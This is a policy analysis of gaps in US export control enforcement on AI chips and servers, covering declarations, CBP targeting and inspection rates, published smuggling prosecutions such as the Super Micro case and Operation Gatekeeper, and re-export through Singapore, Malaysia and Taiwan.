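# Sparse Inspection and Monitoring Gaps in Export Controls on Hardware

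## How a controlled shipment travels and where it can be checked

An export control is a rule that bars sending listed goods to certain countries, buyers or uses without a government licence. States adopt these rules to keep weapons, and the parts and tools used to make them, away from hostile governments and armed groups. Many of the listed goods are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to a congressional subcommittee from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the triggered spark gap, a high-voltage switch that has medical applications and can also detonate a nuclear weapon. Since October 2022 the United States has also required licences for many exports of AI chips, the advanced processors that train and run AI models. The system relies heavily on exporters,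 who classify their own goods, work out whether they need a licence and file the shipping records. Officials physically examine only a small part of what leaves.

Suppose a firm in Malaysia that rents out computing power orders an AI server, a computer that holds several such chips, from an American company. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the item's technical classification, the country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will do with it, according to the introduction to the rules by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2020). BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports and enforces the rules. The recipient can matter more than the country, because sales to some named companies need a licence even when their neighbours can buy the same goods freely.

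For AI chips, the list of countries has changed several times. The October 2022 rules aimed mainly at China and at companies with headquarters there. In October 2023 BIS widened the range of chips and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to counter transshipment, the movement of goods to their destination through an intermediate country, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers. BIS announced on 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, and it never enforced it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). On 13 January 2026 BIS began considering licences to export a narrow range of earlier-generation chips to China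 case by case instead of presuming denial. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists the conditions, which include independent testing and checks on customers.

The Malaysian order usually needed no licence until November 2026, when BIS added Malaysia and four other countries to the list. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes the earlier coverage as about 40 countries, plus any company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. A Malaysian buyer with no such parent and no prohibited use in mind was not covered. So no official had to review the sale beforehand, and the seller alone judged whether the buyer was what it claimed to be.

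Several authorities can step in later. BIS can fine violators and cut off their export privileges. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) controls goods and people at US borders and ports. The Justice Department prosecutes wilful violations, which carry up to 20 years in prison. The State Department handles military items separately. Foreign customs services work under their own countries' laws. BIS is small for its role. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, attribute much of its difficulty enforcing existing checks to a modest budget and outdated technology. Congress added $44 million for fiscal year 2026, and BIS has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which Miller & Chevalier says would be enough to more than double its enforcement team.

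### From the order to the data centre

Some customers buy servers from a chip designer such as Nvidia, others from a server builder such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, and others at the end of a chain of distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, which rarely sell to end customers and instead supply resellers, smaller firms scattered around the world. Each company in the chain knows its own customer but knows less about later buyers.

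At the time of sale, the seller sees documents such as a purchase order, the buyer's corporate details, and perhaps a signed statement of end use. In *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS explains how closely sellers should examine them. The guidance focuses on red flags, which are circumstances that should raise suspicion, such as a customer with little business background, a product that does not fit the buyer's line of work, a buyer who declines routine installation, or a freight company named as the final destination. The seller must investigate any red flag that comes up. If there are none, the seller can rely on what the customer says and repeat it in the official filings.

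Outsiders cannot easily judge how well company screening works. In one case, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China through a Thai company. Nvidia said afterwards that the would-be smugglers had failed its screening and got no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. That is the company's own claim, and it covers only Nvidia's direct sales. A buyer the chip designer turns away can still try a server builder or a reseller.

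The seller's check is even weaker when the buyer claims the goods will stay in the country. Kutz found in 2009 that a seller could legally sell most controlled items within the United States without having to research the buyer. In a recent case, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of Nvidia chips from a North Carolina supplier and acknowledged in writing that such products could not leave the country without a licence. He exported some of them anyway, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* (2025).

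The server builder has an advantage over everyone further down the chain because it has had the working machine on its own premises and knows its serial number. But its compliance staff approve sales based on documents, which colleagues can falsify. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in a March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, that a co-founder of an American server builder and a manager in its Taiwan office worked with an outside broker to sell servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the group prepared false records naming the Southeast Asian company as the end user to get the orders past the builder's compliance team. The builder is Super Micro, which is not a defendant. The Indian Express reports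 in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) that the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty. The charges against the other two remain allegations.

The shipment then goes to a freight forwarder, the firm that arranges transport. Its staff handle the papers and a closed box, which they have little reason to open. They can still notice an odd route, or packaging that does not suit the stated destination, and BIS counts both as red flags.

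Before the box leaves, the exporter or its forwarder files an export declaration, an electronic record of the contents, value, destination and parties. BIS, CBP and the Census Bureau can read the record, but the public cannot. The filing system returns a number that proves only that someone filed, since the exporter supplied every entry. The port is the first place where an officer can open the box and compare the goods with the declaration. Officials told GAO in 2009 that they could not possibly search every package leaving the country.

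In November 2024 Hsu sent chips to Singapore under papers that described them as "Computer Servers", and they travelled on to Hong Kong. In February 2025 Commerce Department agents stopped another of his shipments, containing 32 chips, in Atlanta.

Once the server reaches a transit country, American officers can no longer simply pull it aside for inspection. Local customs officers can, but they see a box, an import record and perhaps a new export record, and they check these against local law. The U.S. Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice, in their *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), observe that many other countries limit their export control powers to direct exports. An onward shipment that breaks American law may therefore break no local rule, and local authorities that do act may do so on other grounds. Singapore, for example, is investigating possible false declarations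 over server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* (2026). Its Home Affairs Ministry complained of limited cooperation from Super Micro, which says it has been responsive.

In the published chip cases, diversion, the transfer of a controlled item to an unauthorised user, place or use, happens most often in transit. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say, many servers were assembled in the United States, then sent to the builder's facilities in Taiwan and on to the Southeast Asian buyer, whose shipping company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. About $510 million worth of servers took this route in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

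A server shipped as declared ends up in a data centre, the only stop after the factory where an inspector could see it running. BIS sends officials to some foreign buyers for end-use checks, before or after shipment. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector needs a record of which machines should be there in order to match serial numbers. BIS has quantities and end users from licence applications and export declarations, but these show total shipments over time, not current inventory. General record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs. Only data centres in a special pre-approved programme must do so, and they report twice a year.

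### Who answers for a resale

American export law still applies to goods after their first delivery or, as the departments put it, "the law follows the goods". If an American company ships an item to a distributor in the United Arab Emirates and asks it to pass the item on to Iran, both companies may be liable, even though the first shipment was an ordinary sale to a friendly country. The rules also cover transfers between users within a foreign country, and some goods made abroad with American parts, software or equipment.

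A seller's liability for what a buyer does later is narrower, because it depends on knowledge. A BIS regulation bars anyone from selling, transporting, financing, storing or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A firm that chose to ignore warning signs is treated as having that knowledge. In 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty and accepted combined penalties of $140 million over sales to an alias of a restricted Chinese military university. BIS argued that Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was.

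BIS has tried to stop companies from protecting themselves by not asking questions. Its guidance tells firms "do not self-blind" and says that a policy of avoiding bad news usually makes a penalty worse. But a duty not to shut out information is much weaker than a duty to look for it. If a designer sells to a distributor, the distributor to a reseller and the reseller to a smuggler, and the designer never learns of anything suspicious, the designer has no duty to investigate. BIS has narrowed this gap for advanced computing goods by treating uncertainty about the final owner as a red flag in itself. That helps when a seller notices the uncertainty, but much less when a plausible end user is listed on the form.

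A smuggler is liable wherever he is, but penalties are harder to collect abroad. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company by its own decision, whereas a criminal case requires an arrest, often followed by extradition. Tracing a chip through a foreign company's books usually requires help from that company's government.

### Three ways a check fails

Every stop on this route has the same basic arithmetic. The inspection rate is the share of shipments, sites or items that somebody actually examines. Detection probability is the chance that a violation is selected for examination and then recognised, which is one chance multiplied by the other:

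detection probability = chance of selection × chance of recognition once selected

In a hypothetical example, officers open 20 of every 1,000 boxes at random, so the inspection rate is 2% and a box of smuggled servers has a 2% chance of being opened. If the officer who opens it recognises the problem half the time, the detection probability is 1%. Targeting means choosing what to inspect by estimated risk instead of at random. Good targeting might make the smuggled box five times as likely to be opened, which raises the detection probability to 5% with no extra inspections. But targeting may also reduce the box's chance of being opened below 2% if its paperwork looks less suspicious than average.

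The simplest failure is that nobody selects the item for a check. The box goes through unopened, or the sale needs no licence and no official reads the file. A higher inspection rate or better targeting can fix this.

Sometimes an inspector selects the item but fails to recognise the violation. In the Super Micro indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants tried to bring this about by staging thousands of non-working replica servers for inspection in a rented warehouse, after the real ones had gone to China. The builder's own auditors visited in August 2025. According to the indictment, a Commerce Department officer visited in December, and Sun lied to the officer about the stored machines. More visits of the same kind would have done little good unless the inspectors had a way to tell a working server from a replica.

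In both of these failures, the goods arrive and no record shows anything wrong, so BIS cannot tell just from a count of smuggled chips found in China whether to hire more inspectors or equip the ones it has.

The remaining failure comes after a successful check, when a recognised violation brings no penalty or one too weak to deter the next offender. Kutz described a manufacturer that had received several warning letters from the Commerce Department for unlicensed exports to Pakistan and India. It made oscilloscopes, which can also be used in weapons development. The need for several letters suggests that the first achieved little. Distance can also hinder enforcement. When prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, they had arrested two of the three defendants, but the third, the manager from the Taiwan office, was a fugitive.

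## Checks on goods leaving the country

A shipment can go through five checks before it leaves the United States. The exporter declares it or claims an exemption. Software compares the names on the record with lists of barred parties. CBP's computers rate its risk. An officer may then hold it and, once it is held, may X-ray or open it. The last step is the only one in which anyone looks at the goods, and the earlier steps rely almost entirely on what the exporter wrote.

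### The declaration and its exemptions

For cargo going by sea, the exporter or its agent must normally file the export declaration at least 24 hours before loading. The carrier may not load the goods until it has either a number proving the filing or a code claiming an exemption. CBP's *Electronic Export Manifest for Vessel Cargo* (2026), a proposed rule, describes two exemptions that cover a lot of trade. Exporters generally need not file for goods worth $2,500 or less. The limit applies to each product code in a shipment, according to *Electronic Submission of Rail Export Manifest Data Proposed by CBP*, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a similar proposal for railways. Exporters also need not file for most goods going to Canada, unless the shipment contains certain controlled items or will travel on to another country. Some approved exporters may file up to five days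 after the goods have left.

An honest exporter of AI hardware will rarely qualify for the low-value exemption. In Hsu's Texas smuggling case, his first purchase was 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips. They cost $10.8 million, or $180,000 each, according to The Wire China, a news magazine on the Chinese economy. But the exporter decides whether an exemption applies, based on the same facts about contents, value and destination that an officer would want to check. When an exporter claims one, CBP gets a code on the carrier's paperwork instead of a record. The agency says the missing data on low-value shipments hampers its enforcement on sea exports.

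The government relies heavily on the export declaration because most controlled goods leave without a licence. In 2005 exporters had licences for only 1.5% of listed dual-use exports by value, excluding those to Canada, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2007). For the rest, the declaration was usually the government's first notice of the shipment. The 1.5% figure is two decades old and predates the chip rules, but the government still relies on licences for some shipments and declarations for the rest. Homeland Security officials told GAO that they generally opposed licensing exemptions because people could more easily divert exempt goods without being noticed. Justice Department officials complained that exempt exports left too little paperwork to prove criminal intent.

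### Records that arrive after the ship has left

Carriers also give CBP a manifest listing everything on board, which CBP could check against the declaration. But a shipping line may sail with an incomplete manifest and finish it up to four business days later, or up to ten calendar days later if it files through an approved electronic system. Most lines file on paper, nearly 11 million forms a year by CBP's estimate, and CBP cannot run paper forms through its targeting software.

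CBP requires the complete manifest before departure for shipments to sixteen countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Together, the sixteen countries take about 8% of US exports by value. Singapore and Thailand are not on the list, although both appear as stops or stated destinations in the published chip cases. These rules also apply only to ships, and Hsu's first shipment went by air.

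A manifest that arrives four days late is nearly useless for stopping a shipment. CBP admits that its officers often do not review late manifests, because carriers cannot track down a container once a foreign port has released it. If officers spot a problem while the ship is at sea, they can ask the carrier to unload the container at the ship's next American port. If the ship has no other American stop, the carrier usually brings the container back on the return voyage.

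Since 2015, CBP has tried to get the data earlier through a voluntary test in which carriers agreed to send electronic manifests 24 hours before loading. Only two carriers were taking part in 2022, and 15 by the end of 2023. They typically still sent the data after departure. CBP called the test a success because it saved some costs and helped to develop practical rules, but conceded that it probably had no security benefit.

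In February 2026 CBP proposed to make early filing compulsory, with eight key items due 24 hours before loading and the rest two hours before. Three months later, CBP's *Automated Commercial Environment (ACE) Export Manifest for Vessel Cargo Test* (2026) still described the complete manifest as generally not due until after departure. Rail has moved faster, with a final rule in August 2026 that sets procedures for CBP to review outgoing rail cargo and send hold or do-not-load messages, according to KPMG's *US CBP finalizes ACE electronic export manifest rail cargo* (2026).

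Canada, China, the European Union, Japan and several others require details of incoming cargo at least 24 hours before the ship leaves the American port. CBP calculates that these countries take about 60% of US exports by value. Their customs services can therefore know what a ship leaving an American port is carrying several days before CBP does.

### What screening can catch

Exporters and forwarders use software to compare their customers' names with the government's lists of restricted companies and people. This works when a listed company orders under its own name or something close to it, but not when the buyer's name isn't listed.

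An export declaration lists the parties to a shipment, but whoever fills it in can leave out the people behind them. Hsu's second order shows how hard those people can be to identify. He bought the chips from Lenovo, the computer maker, and told it that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. The deposit came from Fortune Global, a logistics firm registered in Hong Kong in 2020. The Wire China used a website registration and a supplier's filings to trace Fortune Global to Shengda, a company in Shenzhen that it believes is the real controller.

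CBP's Automated Targeting System then uses the filed data to rate each shipment's risk. Under the proposed rule, the system would issue a documentation hold to notify the filer that something is missing or invalid, and an enforcement hold if the cargo is potentially high risk. An officer would have to review cargo under an enforcement hold before the carrier could load it.

Software like this is good at finding records that are incomplete, contradict each other, or resemble earlier violations, but a careful false declaration has none of these flaws. If someone declares a pallet of AI chips as adapters for an established firm in a friendly country, the software receives the same data it would for a real pallet of adapters from the same sender, so it has to give both pallets the same score. Better software cannot tell them apart without other information, such as a tip, the seller's own sales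 records, an X-ray image or a physical inspection.

The manifest is not fully independent of the declaration, because the carrier gets its description of the cargo from the shipper's side. CBP would refuse vague entries such as "freight of all kinds", but for a sealed container it would accept the description that the shipper declared. A filer who could not reasonably verify a detail could pass on what it believed to be true. These concessions are sensible, since a shipping line cannot open every container it carries, but they mean that the manifest will often repeat what is in the declaration, including any mistakes or lies.

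### How many boxes officers open

CBP says it does not track how many cargo examinations its officers carry out each year, so nobody can work out from its records what share of American sea exports they examine.

The manifest test gives a rough idea of how many containers a computer would pick out. From 2018 to 2023 the system issued enforcement holds on 6,157 of about 2.28 million filings, or one in 370. Neither CBP nor the carriers acted on these holds, because the data came in after the ships had left. CBP expects a similar rate once filing is compulsory, which would mean about 33,000 holds a year on roughly 12 million loaded containers, counted in standard twenty-foot units. It also expects most holds to end without an officer examining the cargo. On those assumptions, the system would lead officers to examine fewer than 17,000 containers a year, or at most about 45 of the roughly 33,000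 that leave each day.

Officers also choose boxes for other reasons, including tips, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount. The test covered only a few volunteer shipping lines, so it provides little evidence about air cargo, parcels or luggage.

CBP does not expect the new rule to increase the number of examinations. The rule's benefit therefore depends on officers making better and earlier choices about which shipments to examine, while the containers are still on the dock.

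CBP has a good case for targeting its inspections. An average examination, including the report, takes an officer about an hour, which CBP estimates costs $101. At that rate, examining all 12 million containers would take about 6,000 officers a full working year and cost $1.2 billion, not counting the cost of delays to shippers. Nearly all the containers would match their paperwork. The law that allows CBP to demand advance data also requires it to balance security against the flow of commerce. Officials made much the same argument to GAO in 2009, after its undercover staff had mailed dummy parts abroad undetected. Targeting lets a small staff concentrate on shipments where a violation seems most likely, with little effect on lawful exporters with clean records.

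CBP cannot show how well its targeting works. To do so, it would have to record how many examinations it conducts and what officers find, and compare the results with those from a random sample of boxes. Without those numbers, a low count of violations could mean that exporters mostly obey the rules or that officers are opening the wrong boxes.

Officers who select the right box still have to recognise what is in it. An X-ray shows shapes and densities, which is enough to find a rifle in a load of clothing but not to identify the model of processor on a circuit board. Opening the box helps more if the officer knows the product or can reach someone who does. Even experts can disagree about what the rules cover. In one case GAO described, agents carried out search warrants because the Commerce Department had determined that some missile-related equipment was controlled. The department later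 decided that the equipment needed no licence, and the case was closed.

### Why arriving goods get more attention

Customs services developed to collect duties on imports, and most of what governments want to stop at a border is coming in. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) describes CBP's job as speeding lawful trade and travel while keeping terrorists, weapons, contraband and inadmissible people out of the country. Officers study manifests and intelligence before an arriving vehicle reaches the border. At the booth, an officer questions the driver and can send the vehicle for a closer search.

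Congress has also focused on inbound scanning. A 2021 law required CBP to plan for scanning, by 2027, every car, truck and freight train that enters by land, according to later GAO testimony. CBP has received more than $2 billion for scanners since 2019, but by February 2025 only 52 of the 153 planned large scanners were fully working. The plans for the southwest border left out nine crossings that together carry nearly 40% of its passenger vehicles. In fiscal 2024, 13 million commercial vehicles and 98.4 million passenger vehicles arrived, and CBP struggles to scan all traffic at that volume even though inbound vehicles are its priority.

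Seaborne imports are a closer comparison, although the available figure is old. GAO found that CBP rated less than 1% of arriving shipments as high risk from fiscal 2009 to 2013. Officials generally had to hold these shipments for examination unless the evidence justified a waiver. GAO also found that CBP lacked accurate data on what happened to the high-risk shipments.

So CBP singled out only a small share of imports too, and the gap between "less than 1%" and 0.27% may not be very large. The bigger difference is timing. Carriers must send import manifests electronically and in advance, and the goods then land in an American port where CBP can hold them. If officers overlook a suspicious import, it may still be in the country days later, where agents can look for it, whereas an overlooked export is by then in another country's jurisdiction.

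### Vehicles, and the border between crossings

No law requires officers to inspect cars, trucks or pedestrians leaving the country. DHS OIG, the internal auditor of the Department of Homeland Security, visited 108 of the 167 land crossings on the Mexican and Canadian borders and found no structured programme for outbound inspections. The frequency of checks and the equipment used varied widely between crossings. HSToday, a trade publication, reported from the same audit that officers at many crossings did no outbound inspections. Officers who did inspect seized $58 million in cash and 2,306 firearms between fiscal 2018 and 2022.

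Several members of Congress have proposed minimum inspection rates. A bill from Senators Hassan and Lankford would require officers to inspect at least 20% of southbound vehicles where practicable (Office of Sen. Hassan, *Senators Hassan, Lankford Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Combat Drug Cartels*). A House version, promoted by the Office of Rep. Vindman, sets the figure at 10%. A bill from Senators Peters and Cornyn would have CBP study scanning 10% of all outbound vehicles and then scan that share (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Peters and Cornyn Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Screening of Vehicles*). Senator Lankford attributes the present gap to the people and drugs coming north, which tie up CBP's resources.

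Even a 20% rate would leave 80% of vehicles unchecked. The two southbound bills are also aimed at guns and cash bound for Mexican cartels. More of these inspections might catch a few smuggled chips by accident, but an officer looking for rifles has little reason to examine a carton of circuit boards. Neither bill's minimum rate would cover traffic to Canada.

Away from the official crossings there is no customs check. The Border Patrol, which is part of CBP, watches the land border with agents, cameras and ground sensors, and CBP and the Coast Guard patrol the coasts by boat and aircraft. These patrols look mainly for people and drugs coming in. For AI chips this gap seems to matter less than the others. Prosecutors in the Super Micro and Texas cases describe commercial shipments with false papers, and neither case depends on an unwatched stretch of border. A buyer who wants hundreds of heavy,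 fragile and expensive machines has good reason to prefer ordinary freight, as long as the ordinary checks let it through.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In the Texas case, the checks both worked and failed on real shipments. The Department of Justice announced the case as Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025, in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and others exported or tried to export about 7,000 Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who heads the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese IT company. Both pleaded not guilty. In December 2026, The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* still described the relabelling at the centre of the case as alleged.

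No one challenged Hsu's first shipment, which reached Hong Kong through Singapore. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the 60 baseboards were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Lenovo says it made a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork. A logistics company then collected the goods in North Carolina, drove them to New York and flew them out.

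Lenovo's file named an American end user, while the export papers showed the same goods going to Singapore. Anyone who compared the two would have had reason to ask questions, but a seller has no routine access to its customer's export declarations, and CBP does not receive the seller's files on domestic sales.

BIS agents in Atlanta stopped a shipment that was the first part of a $55.6 million order. Its 32 units were baseboards, not single chips. This was the only time in the case that the government stopped goods leaving the country. The Wire China, which worked from court documents, does not report what drew the agents' attention, so it is unclear whether the targeting system prompted the stop.

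The goods then went through warehouses in the New York area. Prosecutors allege that workers there, under Gong's direction, covered the Nvidia labels and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. Investigators found five instances of chips going to these warehouses for relabelling. They say the shipments then went to Canada, declared as "adapters", and probably on to China. Shipping the chips to China through Canada would have required an export declaration, because the Canadian exemption does not cover goods passing through to another country.

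The alleged relabelling would have weakened the last check as well as the earlier ones. An officer can detect a false description by opening the box, but if the labels were also false, he would have found a product that had an uninformative name and looked roughly like what the papers described. The fake name would not have fooled someone who knew the hardware, as the defendants' own side later showed.

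Information from outside the shipping records ended the scheme. In early May 2025 agents "received information" that pallets of Nvidia chips bound for China were sitting in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent two days later, and soon afterwards its agents quietly removed the chips. The smugglers seem to have believed that thieves had taken them. A person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for the chips' return, provided a team could inspect them first.

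Yuan allegedly organised that team. On 27 May, while investigators watched on surveillance cameras, its members opened the SANDKYAN boxes and compared the contents with photographs of Nvidia-labelled boards. They were satisfied, and payment soon arrived in a government-controlled account. When trucks came for the chips the next day, BIS agents detained the goods. The team had needed the right photographs and a few minutes to recognise the product under its false label. An export officer could do the same if the box were selected for inspection and someone had told the officer what to compare it with.

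Prosecutors accuse Yuan of trying to get around another check, the questions officials ask after they detain goods. They allege that he agreed to have the inspectors avoid saying that the goods were going to China, and that he directed discussions about a story his company could tell to get detained equipment released. Detention gives officials time, but unless they find their own evidence, they still have to rely on what the parties tell them.

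The case does not show how large the problem is. Some of the pallets in New Jersey came from a vendor in Massachusetts rather than from Hsu, so the warehouses were handling goods from more than one source. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, asked The Wire China how many more such schemes there were. That can't be determined from the number of prosecutions, because a check that misses a shipment leaves no record of the miss. Heim also thinks stopping all smuggling would not be worth the cost, and he expects some to continue whatever the government does.

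Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, says that somebody reported the New Jersey pallets "out of the goodness of their heart" and that BIS had no means of rewarding them. He points to a bill in Congress that would give people more reason to report violations, and suggests that informants could receive a share of the penalty. Warehouse workers, drivers and clerks see the goods themselves, which port officers mostly do not, and a worker who has just put a new label on an old product can tell without software that something is wrong.

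## Transit countries and re-export

Many of the chips in the published smuggling cases went first to a third country, most often in Southeast Asia. Before November 2026, American sellers could usually ship to these countries without a licence. The first shipment can look lawful because the goods do go to the country on the export declaration. American rules apply again when someone re-exports the goods, but by then American officers cannot inspect them.

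### From arrival to re-export

Suppose an airline flies a crate of servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The shipping papers list a Malaysian company as the consignee, or intended recipient. The crate arrives in a free zone, an area at a port or airport where goods can wait without import duty because, for customs purposes, they have not entered the country's market. Malaysian customs officers can open the crate there, but they have less reason to than at an ordinary border, where much of their work is assessing duty.

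Plenty of lawful trade is recorded as sales to one country while the goods ship directly to another. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that the vast majority of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their destinations without entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

While the crate waits, the Malaysian company may sell it to someone else, who becomes the new consignee. The resale does not make the original export declaration wrong, and nobody has to correct it. Malaysian customs may learn the new owner's name, but BIS will learn it only if somebody passes it on.

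A forwarder may then repack the goods, sometimes for an ordinary reason such as combining small orders into one load. Once the original carton is gone, an officer at the next stop cannot match its markings with the American record and has to open the new carton to find a serial number.

Finally, a local firm files a new export declaration, naming itself as the exporter and stating the contents, value and destination. The local customs service has authority over that filing and can punish false statements in it. BIS claims authority over the re-export but doesn't automatically receive a copy of the filing, so its records of the shipment end at Kuala Lumpur. If the next stop is mainland China, officers there enforce Chinese rules, including Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports, but not US export controls.

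Governments can exchange these records on request, but someone must first know there is a reason to ask. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the country began investigating the cloud computing firm Megaspeed in February 2025 and realised only around June that BIS was also interested in it, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

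### Singapore

Singapore requires a permit, with some exemptions, to export, transship or bring in transit the items on its strategic goods list. According to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), officials draw the list from the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between states on exports of arms and dual-use items, and from the European Union's dual-use list, which combines the lists of four such agreements. The United States wrote its AI chip rules on its own, so an item can need a US licence without appearing on Singapore's list.

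Traders who need a permit from Singapore Customs must apply at least five working days before loading, or before arrival if the goods are in transit. The supporting documents listed in the agency's *Individual Permit* include a statement from the end user, and either the supplying country's export licence or confirmation that its controls on onward transfer do not apply. An official who reads these is in effect checking the supplying country's rules as well as Singapore's, but only when the goods need a permit. Listed goods outside the most sensitive categories can pass through a free zone without one, unless they move to another free zone or stay longer than 21 days after arriving by air, or 45 days by sea. Unlisted goods generally need a permit only if an officer has notified the trader, or if the trader knows or has reason to suspect a link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or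 the missiles that carry them.

Singapore Customs tells traders that Singapore does not enforce other governments' unilateral sanctions, though businesses should take them into account. An April 2025 circular, summarised in Chambers' *Singapore Customs Circular Highlights Compliance Expectations for Advanced Semiconductors and AI Technologies*, adds that the government does not condone deliberate use of Singapore to get around such controls.

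The authorities have so far used fraud law to act on that. After an anonymous tip, they charged three people in February 2025 over servers that suppliers sent to Singapore and that then went to Malaysia. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, executives of the Aperia group are accused of telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. By November 2026, five people and six companies had been charged. According to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, the newest defendant, Shi Bingjie, faces 41 charges of acquiring the proceeds of crime, which concern 917 servers worth more than $100 million that two of the companies bought from Aperia. Shi is due back in court on 4 January 2027. The police say the servers may have contained Nvidia chips but do not claim that all of them did.

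These are allegations. To prove fraud, prosecutors need to show that a buyer lied to a supplier, not that any server reached China or that Singapore forbids sending one there. Each proceeds charge also carries up to ten years in prison, compared with two years for a first offence of moving listed goods without a permit. However, the fraud charge covers only buyers who lied when they bought, and proving it depends on evidence from the suppliers.

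### Malaysia

Until July 2025 Malaysia had no permit requirement specifically for AI chips. On 14 July its trade ministry, MITI, announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US-origin AI chips would immediately require a permit. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) says the aim is to "close regulatory gaps" while the ministry considers adding the chips to its list of controlled items.

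For now, Malaysia's export control requirement for advanced AI chips rests on a catch-all clause in its Strategic Trade Act, which obliges anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that an unlisted item will go to a restricted use to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving it. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* ties the clause to weapons of mass destruction, which makes it a poor fit for a server bought to train a chatbot. If the trade ministry (MITI) put the chips on the ordinary control list, a prosecutor could point to the item and the missing permit. Under the catch-all, the defence has more room to dispute what the exporter knew.

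The permit applies only to AI chips leaving Malaysia. Importing them requires no permit, and MITI, like Singapore Customs, says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Giving customs false information about such goods is a separate offence.

Malaysian customs has since used these powers in a free zone. On 15 October 2026, officers at the country's main airport intercepted 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million. The papers described them as electric components, and nobody had obtained a permit. Officers had seized 72 servers in the same zone in June, and they believe one syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts, according to *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (Associated Press, 2026). The October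 servers had arrived from one Asian country and were leaving for another. If they originally came from the United States, they had already made at least one stop before Malaysia, so a BIS record of the original export might not mention Malaysia.

Malaysia has also moved closer to American policy without adopting American law. When Washington blacklisted several firms in the region in November 2026, Malaysia's government pledged to tell data-centre operators not to host them or lease them space, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. An article on aligning export controls in Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States worries some members of parliament. One asked whether Malaysia would have to sanction China, its largest trading partner, if Washington did. China accounted for 17.7% of Malaysia's trade in 2025, according to Malaysiakini's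 *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

### Taiwan, Thailand and Hong Kong

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted senior managers at Taiwanese firms and at the Taiwan branches of international companies. They accuse them of illegally selling Super Micro servers with advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, counts nine defendants, including Nvidia and Super Micro staff. These are still allegations, but the case appears closer to an American export case than to Singapore's fraud charges, because Taiwan's prosecutors allege an illegal export under their own law.

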